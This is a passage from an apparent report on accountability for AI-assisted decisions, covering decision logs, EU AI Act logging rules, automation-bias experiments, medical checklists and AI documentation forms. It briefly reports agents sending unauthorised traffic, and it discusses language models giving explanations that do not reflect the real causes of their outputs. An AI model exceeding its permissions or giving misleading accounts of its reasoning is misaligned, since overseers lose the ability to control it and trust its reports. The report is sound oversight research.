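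Reviewers also have to sample whole cases rather than individual entries. If each case takes twelve steps, 10,000 cases produce 120,000 entries. To recognise the double payslip, a reviewer needs at least the entry with the payslips and the one with the calculation. If she reads a random 5% of entries, or 6,000, the chance that she sees both for a given case is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. If she instead picks 5% of cases at random and reads every step, she still reads 6,000 entries but has a one-in-20 chance of seeing both.

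Whoever reads a decision log still has to understand what it shows. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

When an agent does the work, a person often approves a standing instruction in advance, such as "stop payments above the income limit", and the agent applies it to thousands of cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for such instructions too, so the approver field should identify that person and the exact wording they approved. The office can still require a human decision for the riskiest steps. Faramesh, a control system that Solozobov describes, labels each action an agent proposes as permitted, denied or deferred, and a deferred action waits for a person's approval.

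An agent also chooses between options, and a list of completed actions leaves out the ones it rejected. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a "decision artifact" that stores the request, the policies in force, the options considered and the reasons for rejecting some of them. In its example, a compliance officer asks for a report on a dataset, and the system has to choose between services that differ in price and location. Rules on where data may go exclude some of these services. Chernov tested a prototype on two published sets of policy rules. The artifact contained the answers to all six of his audit questions, while an ordinary log of accepted and refused requests contained the answers to two. He wrote the questions himself, and the test covered only the stages where fixed rules filter the options and the system selects one. An auditor can repeat such a choice from the record, but a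 language model's choices are much harder to check.

If a step runs on a supplier's system, the office may see only the result. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier provide a signed reference to its own log, with the model version and hashes of the relevant files. An auditor could then check that the two logs are consistent without seeing the supplier's confidential data. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, include auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents. They say that questions about multi-agent systems and supply chains are still a matter of research.

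### Why a model's stated reasons may not be the causes

A language model can give a reason for every step, but an office that logs that reason as the cause may be recording the wrong one. The model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, by producing words that plausibly follow what came before, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the calculation behind the recommendation. The model might write "income above limit" when the claimant's address was the deciding factor. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language models don't always say what they think*. Solozobov accepts a similar limit for his own format, which can record a machine-learning system's inputs, its outputs and who authorised its use, but not the reasoning in between.

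The stated reason still belongs in the log, as part of the AI output. To look for the cause, the office can rerun the case with one thing changed. If version 2.3 recommends "stop" with both payslips and "continue" with only the corrected one, the extra payslip made the difference. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the office has to run each variant several times. It can rerun the case only if it has logged the exact inputs, version, prompt and settings, and if the supplier still makes that version available.

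### Logging duties in EU law

The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory for "high-risk" systems, including those that score loan applicants or filter CVs. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

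*Article 12* sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a benefits tool, the law states the purposes of logging but does not specify which fields to record, and it does not mention the caseworker's reason for a decision or what she saw on her screen.

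Solozobov describes the Act as requiring tamper-resistant logs, but *Article 12* does not use that term, as Help Net Security points out. The Help Net Security article, written by someone developing a log-signing tool, argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. That seems too strong, because an ordinary log could still have led the data manager to the double payslip. It would help the office less in a dispute with a claimant who suspected that staff had changed it.

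Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. That minimum would have covered the invented claimant, who telephoned after 42 days. But the London mother fought for three years after her council wrongly stopped her housing benefit, and an office that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence long before such a dispute ended.

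These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply, unless the design changes significantly after that. A benefits office in the EU that adopted its tool in early 2026 could therefore have four years to prepare.

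Two draft standards are meant to supply the detail that *Article 12* leaves out. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common requirements for AI logs and a model for organising the information in them. The European one, prEN 18229-1, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers how to choose which events to log, store and protect the records, and respect privacy. It relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its content.

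Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The international standard had reached its final draft, while the European one was still out for comment. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version of the international standard. If it is published on that date, providers will have less than six months to adapt their logs before the first deadline. Human oversight has a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, although some older descriptions of prEN 18229-1 say that it also covers that subject.

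### Privacy limits on logging

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a decision also contains a lot of information about the claimant's pay and household, and about how the caseworker spends her day. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, which is difficult without records. But it also requires them to hold no more personal data than they need and, in some circumstances, to erase it.

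Erasing a payslip from a log entry changes the entry's hash, which breaks the hash chain. If the office keeps the payslip in a separate store and puts only its hash in the log, it can delete the payslip without breaking the chain.

Solozobov writes that hashing personal data satisfies the GDPR's requirement to minimise it, but a plain hash gives short values little protection. If the log contains the hash of a monthly income below £10,000, recorded to the penny, there are only a million possibilities. A computer can hash them all within seconds and find the match. The office can prevent this by adding a long, secret random value to the income before hashing it. It could also encrypt each claimant's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted.

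Once the payslip is gone, nobody can recover the figures from its hash. An auditor can check whether a copy supplied by the claimant is genuine, but if no copy survives, she cannot reconstruct the decision. The office therefore has to decide how long to keep the payslips themselves, and the time claimants have to appeal is a better guide than the six-month minimum for logs.

Staff have reason to worry about the log too. The recorded times that help an auditor spot automatic approvals would also let a manager rank caseworkers by speed, which would discourage them from opening payslips. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers, and recommend limiting access to the log and recording who looks at it. The benefits office could give reviewers a code instead of each caseworker's name, and reveal the name only when they need to ask the caseworker about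 a particular case.

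## Experiments on people who must account for their decisions

A decision log is supposed to make a benefits caseworker check a claimant's payslips, because she may later have to explain her decision. Researchers can test this by giving people an automated aid that is sometimes wrong and telling only some of them, chosen at random, that they will have to justify their decisions. Only a handful of such experiments exist, mostly with students, and their results conflict.

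### Students and pilots with an automated aid

In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA built a simple flight task to measure how often an automated aid leads people into error. As Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students steered a symbol towards a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail, whereas the other instruments were always right.

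The aid gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students who watched the instruments themselves. At six other events the aid's advice contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%, so blind trust doesn't explain this. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. The sensible aim is therefore to get people to check such an aid while continuing to use it.

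In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability has that effect. They gave students a similar task and made some of them feel accountable for speed, accuracy or overall performance. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012), a review for the US aviation regulator, reports that students who had to answer for accuracy or overall performance followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer events. They also checked the aid against other instruments more often, and did not take significantly longer to respond. But their instruments were all on one screen, while the caseworker has to open another document, so checking would probably take her longer.

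Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found a similar benefit among 52 students identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Students with a decision aid that was 60% reliable made more errors than those with one that was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

Adding a second person seems less useful. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better if the researchers had told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's advice.

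Professional pilots responded differently from students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put experienced airline pilots in a simulator with an aid that sometimes failed. They told the accountable group that they would monitor and evaluate how the pilots used the automation, and that the pilots would have to justify their strategies in an interview. They told the other group that a computer had broken down and nobody would collect performance data, and they switched off the monitors and pointed the video camera away. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly.

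One plausible reason the prospect of an interview had no detectable effect is that airline pilots already answer to their employer, the regulator and their passengers. Their habits may also be harder to change. The more experienced pilots in this study showed more automation bias, as Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu note. Or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. If pilots' existing duties explain the result, a log may help a caseworker who already has a supervisor less than the student experiments suggest.

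### Why feeling accountable is weaker evidence

After the flights, the pilots filled in a questionnaire. Those who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to have double-checked it, and they had missed fewer events. The researchers had decided at random who would face an interview, but they could not decide who would feel accountable, so this result does not show that feeling accountable made pilots more careful. Careful pilots might both feel accountable and check their instruments without either causing the other.

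An invented example with 20 pilots shows how large a gap this could produce. Each careful pilot misses one event and each less careful pilot misses three, regardless of how they feel.

| | Feel accountable | Do not feel accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Careful pilots | 8 | 2 |
| Less careful pilots | 2 | 8 |
| Average events missed | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The pilots who feel accountable miss barely half as many events, although the feeling has no effect. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a pilot who remembers having checked everything may be more likely to say afterwards that he felt accountable. The researchers found the pattern in an analysis they made after the main comparison had failed, and anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

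Summaries of such results can hide the difference. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) summarise the student and pilot experiments together, reporting that participants in both who perceived themselves as accountable made significantly fewer errors. The summary leaves out how the groups the researchers had created compared with each other, and a reader could easily take it as proof that making pilots accountable improves their flying. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu do report that comparison, but they still advise airlines to build a culture in which pilots internalise accountability. That may be good advice, but the pilot experiment did not test it.

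Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found almost the reverse of the pilots' pattern. He told half of his 40 participants that they would be interviewed after playing a computer game with an automated partner, and the other half that he was collecting no data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. An office therefore can't rely on a staff survey to find out whether its log is changing behaviour, and would learn more by counting how often people open the payslips.

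### Making people stop and give a reason

A form can also make people think without the threat of an interview. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals while a simulated AI made suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. These obstacles significantly reduced overreliance, so people followed fewer wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They did not eliminate overreliance, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so an office might see the least improvement among the staff who most need it.

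None of those designs required a written reason, and very few experiments have. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this requirement in a data science course at a US university. They knew of only one earlier study in writing education, which had combined a log of AI use with lessons on working with AI, so nobody could separate the effect of the log from that of the lessons.

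Students wrote short proposals for analysing data, and a language model, GPT-4.1, gave eight suggestions for improving each one. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of the eight bad. These four contained an invented theory with invented references, an irrelevant data source, a wrong conclusion from possible results, and an unsuitable structure. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

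Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the good ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. They had become better at telling good advice from bad, rather than more suspicious of all advice. They had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so the paperwork did not favour accepting.

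Making people respond to suggestions one by one seems to achieve little on its own. Of the students who judged each suggestion separately without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight, compared with 32% of a third group, who could accept everything with a single choice. Among those who gave reasons, 16% accepted all eight, although the difference from 31% narrowly missed statistical significance.

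The students worked anonymously and for no grade, so they had little to fear from a reader, though they knew that a class discussion would follow. This suggests that a compulsory reason can help even if nobody holds the writer to account. But the benefit may have come from the extra time that giving reasons took, rather than from the writing itself. Tao and colleagues did not test the effect of extra time alone.

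Many of the reasons were poor. Students who accepted bad suggestions often wrote something like "worth adding" or repeated the benefit that the AI had promised. Some pasted the same phrase under several suggestions. Of the students who correctly rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it was factually wrong. More objected that it contradicted the proposal or was irrelevant to it, but those objections would not have protected them against an invented theory that fit the proposal. A supervisor who counted these rejections as successful checks would overestimate how well her staff could spot a fabrication.

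In the invented benefits office, 6 in every 100 "stop" recommendations are wrong. If caseworkers behaved like these students, requiring a reason would reduce the wrong recommendations they accept from about 3.9 to 2.5 per 100. Excluding students who accepted every suggestion, those who wrote reasons typically took 22 seconds longer per suggestion. That would add 37 minutes per 100 recommendations, or roughly 25 minutes for each error avoided. This would be a small amount of time, but Tao and colleagues warn against applying their acceptance rates to ordinary use, because half of the suggestions in their experiment were bad. Caseworkers who see only 6 wrong recommendations in 100 may stop looking for them.

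*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal for learning from cases in which clinicians override an AI, calls for responses of one or two clicks, because a clinician may face dozens of recommendations an hour. It says that even ten seconds of structured input for each would create "intolerable friction". The proposal does not test this claim, but the worry is reasonable. One-click responses would show designers which advice clinicians reject but, if clinicians behave like the students, would not make them think harder about it.

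Changing people's incentives is another option. In an experiment with 180 participants, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that some incentive schemes significantly reduced overreliance on AI and improved results. It attributes overreliance to badly designed incentives as well as to the person deciding. Requiring a written reason is therefore likely to have less effect in an office that rewards caseworkers for closing cases quickly.

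### Reasons written by an AI

The office could save the 22 seconds by having the tool draft the reason for the caseworker to approve, and every decision would then have a fluent explanation on file. But the caseworker would have one more piece of AI output to check, and it might persuade her of something false. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking whether they were accurate or consistent.

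In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals in a real selection task. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI help selected better proposals than those without it, as measured against later in-depth expert reviews. Adding rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their selections further.

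*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar difference between agreement and accuracy. Over some 6,400 trials, people made predictions from census or student data with an AI's help, under four explanation conditions. The type of explanation affected how often they followed the AI, but had no significant effect on how often they were right. This can happen because people who follow the AI more often also follow more of its mistakes. The explanations written to be most persuasive appeared less effective, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

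An AI can also give reasons that look careful but are wrong. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave a language-model agent 60 difficult payments from a simulated dataset, half of them fraudulent. A conventional statistical model had already scored each payment. The agent could look up that score, the transaction details, the accounts' other transfers and similar past cases before giving a verdict with a written rationale. It was right in 39 cases, compared with 43 for a rule that labelled a payment as fraud if its score was at least 0.5. The agent disagreed with the statistical model eight times and was wrong in six of those cases, often with a coherent rationale.

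One of these cases was a fraudulent payment to an account that had taken money from nine different senders. The statistical model put the probability of fraud at 0.677. In the rationale, the agent called that score the strongest piece of evidence but concluded that the payment was legitimate, because the most similar legitimate payment on file resembled it more closely than the most similar fraudulent one did.

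Sharma concludes that the rationales created misplaced confidence, but this is his interpretation, since the study involved no human reviewers and did not measure whether the explanations convinced anyone. The evidence that the agent made matters worse is also weak. If its departures from the statistical model were as likely to be right as wrong, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still occur about 29% of the time.

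The rationales did prove useful when Sharma read them together. In all eight disagreements, the agent had called the payment legitimate and cited its similarity to a legitimate one. A reviewer who saw only one case might have found this argument persuasive, but its appearance in all eight suggested a repeated fault. An office that stores AI-written reasons should have someone look for arguments that recur in decisions later found to be wrong.

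### Audited roads and filmed police officers

Students and online workers have little to lose if they make a mistake. Two large field trials, neither involving AI, studied officials with money or a career at stake.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that they would certainly be audited. To measure theft independently of the villages' accounts, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained, and Olken's team used local prices and wages to work out what each road should have cost. The certain audits reduced the share of reported spending that was missing by about 8 percentage points, from a little under 30%. However,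 officials who expected an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to relatives. They may have done so because auditors would find missing money but would have more difficulty objecting to the hiring.

Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned cameras to roughly half of 2,224 police officers in Washington, DC. They detected no effect on how often officers used force or how often civilians complained about them.

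The most obvious difference is how likely somebody was to examine the record. The Indonesian officials knew that an auditor would go through their project. Police officers knew that a camera was running, but a department can watch only a fraction of its footage, so an officer might reasonably expect nobody to look unless something went wrong. A decision log that nobody samples is more like the camera than the audit. But Olken's result doesn't show how much a small increase in sampling would achieve. He compared a 4% chance of an audit with near certainty, and a supervisor who goes from reading 5% of entries to 10% may see no change.

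The behaviour also differed. Stealing from a road project takes weeks or months of planning, which leaves time to weigh the risk. An officer often decides to use force within seconds, and a frightened officer may not think about the camera at all. Skipping the payslips is probably somewhere between the two, since it can be a deliberate way to save time or a habit the caseworker no longer notices.

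The police trial may also have missed a real effect. Officers with and without cameras worked alongside each other, so a colleague's camera could have influenced officers in the comparison group. Records of force and complaints are also an imperfect measure of conduct. If officers with cameras used force less often but reported it more faithfully, the two changes could cancel out in the records. Olken avoided this problem by measuring the roads. Cameras may also have added little because the police were already under a good deal of scrutiny, including from bystanders with phones. The two trials differ in too many ways to establish which of these explanations is right.

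The easiest lesson for the benefits office to apply is that it could tell caseworkers in advance that someone will compare a share of their decisions with the payslips, and then do so. It should also watch for problems moving to areas that nobody checks, as with the jobs for relatives. If reviewers check only "stop" decisions, for example, caseworkers may become careless about payments that should not continue.

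### What short tasks cannot show

Most of the laboratory experiments lasted no more than a few hours, but a caseworker may fill in the same log for years. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, and that in earlier experiments an authority figure was usually present. In a longer study, the organisers of a forecasting tournament randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those who had to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than those who had to answer for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. This is a reason not to assume that checks on procedure always beat checks on results. But unlike forecasters, who learn whether they were right, a caseworker may never find out that she stopped a payment wrongly.

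Experiments on AI advice rarely deal with such changes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people decide. Only 51 considered how people's behaviour might change with repeated use. People may come to trust a tool too much, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when to rely on it, and an average over a short trial can hide these changes.

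Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect on someone who is using a tool for the first time from the effect of having become used to it:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The same distinction applies to a rule that caseworkers must write a reason. Suppose that, six months after the office introduces the rule, caseworkers who have just started following it accept wrong advice 24 percentage points less often than colleagues who never have to write reasons. Caseworkers who have followed it from the start have found a stock phrase, and accept wrong advice only 6 points less often. The immediate effect is a 24-point reduction, and habituation has undone 18 points of it. A one-hour experiment would have measured a reduction close to 24 points.

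These experiments differ from routine work in several other ways. Wrong advice was common, occurring in 12 of 100 events in the flight task and half of the suggestions in the writing course, whereas real staff may go for days without meeting an error. Participants had no backlog and no manager whose opinions they had learned to anticipate, so they had little reason to write defensively. The experiments provide evidence about preventing mistakes but almost none about detecting them, because none tested whether someone who later read the participants' reasons would catch more of their mistakes.

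An office could fill some of these gaps itself with a design that Wang and Baiocchi propose for testing AI tools. It would randomly assign caseworkers to four groups. One group would write reasons throughout the trial, one would never write them, one would start in different months, and one would write them from the beginning and stop in different months. Comparing caseworkers who had just started writing reasons with those who had done so for longer would show whether the benefit fades. Tracking those who had stopped would show whether they still open the payslips when no form requires a reason. The office would also have to re-check a random sample of decisions from every group against the payslips.

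## Trials and compliance checks of standard forms

Hospitals have tested standard forms by counting how many patients died or came to harm before and after staff began using them. Most research on standard forms for AI systems counts how many forms exist and how many of their fields are filled in. The medical studies are therefore the better guide to whether a template prevents errors, while the AI studies mainly show how organisations respond when told to complete one.

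### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, confirming details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

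Health systems adopted the checklist quickly. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, starting in July 2010, and the requirement soon covered every hospital in the province that performed surgery. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterward, using data from 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

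A modest benefit in Ontario is still quite possible, because the confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. But the interval excludes a benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals. If deaths in Ontario had fallen in the same proportion, the rate afterwards would have been about 0.38%. Ontario's estimate is also much more precise, because it is based on nearly 1,500 deaths, while the percentages in the earlier study imply fewer than 90.

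### Why the checklist achieved less in Ontario

Part of the difference may come from how researchers studied the checklist. Both studies compared results before and after hospitals introduced it and had no control group, so other changes during that time could have affected the results. Staff in the eight hospitals knew they were being studied, which sometimes improves performance. Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish it. Urbach and colleagues found significantly fewer complications at six of their 101 hospitals and significantly more at three. If the checklist had no effect at any hospital, chance would have produced about five significant results, and a team at one of the six could have written an encouraging paper.

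In 2014, Urbach and colleagues wrote that no randomised trial had yet shown the checklist to work. A Norwegian trial published the following year introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order and found fewer complications, so study design is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that a checklist works only when staff choose it, rather than when a ministry imposes it. Urbach suggested this in HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, saying that a mandate may not change a hospital's culture as motivated staff can. His data give this little support, because hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener, did no better than late adopters. But the date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm, and most of the hospitals may have acted because they knew the reporting duty was coming.

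Training is a more plausible explanation. Apart from the study in eight hospitals, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or with further checklists covering the whole hospital stay. Ontario required no formal team training. 97 of the 101 hospitals there ran some kind of educational programme or special intervention, but the programmes were not standardised and some may have been very short.

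Staff may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Patients with a fully completed checklist had 77% lower odds of death than patients had before its introduction, while those with a partly completed checklist did no better than before.

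Urbach and colleagues warn that selection probably explains much of the link between thorough completion and survival in that comparison. A team operating on someone who is bleeding heavily has less time for a checklist, and that patient is more likely to die whether or not the team completes it. Full completion also doesn't seem to be essential. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, the eight hospitals achieved their gains without completing every item, and specialists still debate whether the checklist or an accompanying change in culture produced them.

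Nobody can tell from the available data which of these explanations is right. But almost every Ontario hospital reported near-perfect completion, and none had a significant fall in deaths. A manager at the invented benefits office who knows that her staff complete 99% of their forms therefore knows very little about whether they make fewer mistakes.

### Handovers between hospital doctors

The best results for a standard form come from a study of I-PASS, in which the form was only one part of a larger programme. I-PASS is a fixed order for handing patients over to a colleague, in writing and in conversation, when a hospital doctor's shift ends. The doctor gives the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of things to do, and plans for what might go wrong. The colleague then repeats the main points back.

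*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) describes the introduction of the I-PASS handover programme for trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a 23% reduction. Injuries caused by errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

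This study also lacked a randomised control group, but its design rules out some of the usual doubts. The hospitals started at different times, and each compared the same months of the year. Research nurses counted errors by searching patients' records as well as collecting reports from staff. The two physicians who classified each incident did not know whether it had happened before or after the change. Injuries that no one could have prevented stayed at about 3 per 100 admissions. They would probably have fallen too if the patients had been healthier or the nurses less thorough the second time. However, the nurses knew which period they were working in, and the physicians' first judgements agreed only about 70% of the time.

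The researchers checked handovers for 14 items that a good one should include, and doctors included each item more often after the change. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the others, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, which could be due to chance. More of the written handovers had a medication list, yet medication errors, the most common type, barely changed. Many of these errors probably start when someone prescribes or measures out a drug, and a handover form can do little to prevent them.

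I-PASS came with a two-hour workshop, role-playing, a computer course, training for senior doctors and a publicity campaign. Senior doctors also watched handovers and gave feedback. Starmer and colleagues say they cannot tell which parts mattered most. An organisation that copies only the form is therefore doing something they did not test.

The medical forms also differ from the benefits manager's template. A surgical team uses its checklist minutes before an operation, in front of colleagues who can object, and a doctor who receives an I-PASS handover has to show that she has understood it. The benefits manager filled in her template once, before her AI tool went live, and the safeguard she wrote down did not make the caseworker open the payslips on 3 March. The closest equivalent to a surgical checklist would be a compulsory field for the latest net pay, which the caseworker would have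 to complete before stopping any payment.

### What developers leave out of model cards

Researchers have counted model cards more often than any other form for AI. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it performs badly. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2018. Developers who share models on the website Hugging Face usually decide for themselves how much of a card to complete.

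*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to look for information on about 98,000 models. It found a licence for 73% of them and a named dataset for 39%, but technical limitations for only 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. Only 19 models had a figure for energy consumption. Developers thus tend to fill in the fields that help people use a model and omit those that might discourage its use.

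Such percentages depend heavily on the method of counting. The same study found no intended use or ethical considerations for any model. The software probably failed to recognise the information, since *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found intended use among the recurring subjects of the 100 model cards it examined. An earlier count of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found licences for 32% and training datasets for 14%. The higher figures in 2026 might reflect better documentation, a different selection of models, or a more generous definition.

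*AI Transparency Atlas* also looked at how much detail the cards contained. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its computing needs and the measures used to evaluate it. About 65% addressed safety and 60% bias, though often superficially. A program that only counts filled fields would miss this, because it would count a safety section as complete even if it consisted only of "users should be aware of possible risks".

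Hardly anyone has tested whether model cards change what people do. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards, then added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Weekly downloads of those models tended to rise. This gives developers a reason to write better cards, but it doesn't show that users chose more suitable models or made fewer mistakes with them.

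Completion rates will soon be even less informative, because language models can now fill in the cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), the software left considerably more sections empty when it could not read the research paper about a model, which is better than inventing answers. But an automatically completed card can only repeat what is already written down. The benefits manager had to look for her tool's weaknesses to complete her template. If software had filled it in from the supplier's documents, she might never have found out about corrected payslips.

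### Government forms in Canada and the UK

Canada has gone furthest in attaching consequences to a form. Federal departments must complete its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire, before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The questions include who is affected, how easily the department could reverse a decision, where the data come from and what the department has done to reduce the risks. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. At the highest, the department also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration.

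Departments score their own systems, which gives them an incentive to answer generously. If a department has enough safeguards in place, the questionnaire takes 15% off the system's risk score. This can move a tool from just inside the third level down to the second, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction can encourage departments to add real safeguards, but it can also encourage them to merely describe the existing ones more favourably.

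Departments must also publish their assessments. They have published dozens, whereas a federal register launched in November 2025 lists more than 400 AI systems. A system that translates documents or forecasts demand may not need an assessment, so the gap does not show how many departments have ignored the rule.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mainly serves to inform the public. Its template has fields for a tool's purpose, its role in decisions, the team responsible for it, the data it uses and its risks. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than law. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records. The number has grown since, but a record is still not a condition for using a tool. If the benefits office were a central government department, it could use its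 tool to stop payments for months before the public learned that the tool existed.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to software that employers use to select candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

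The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next stage. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum.

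For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. These numbers are very low for such common software, but the researchers could not say how many employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

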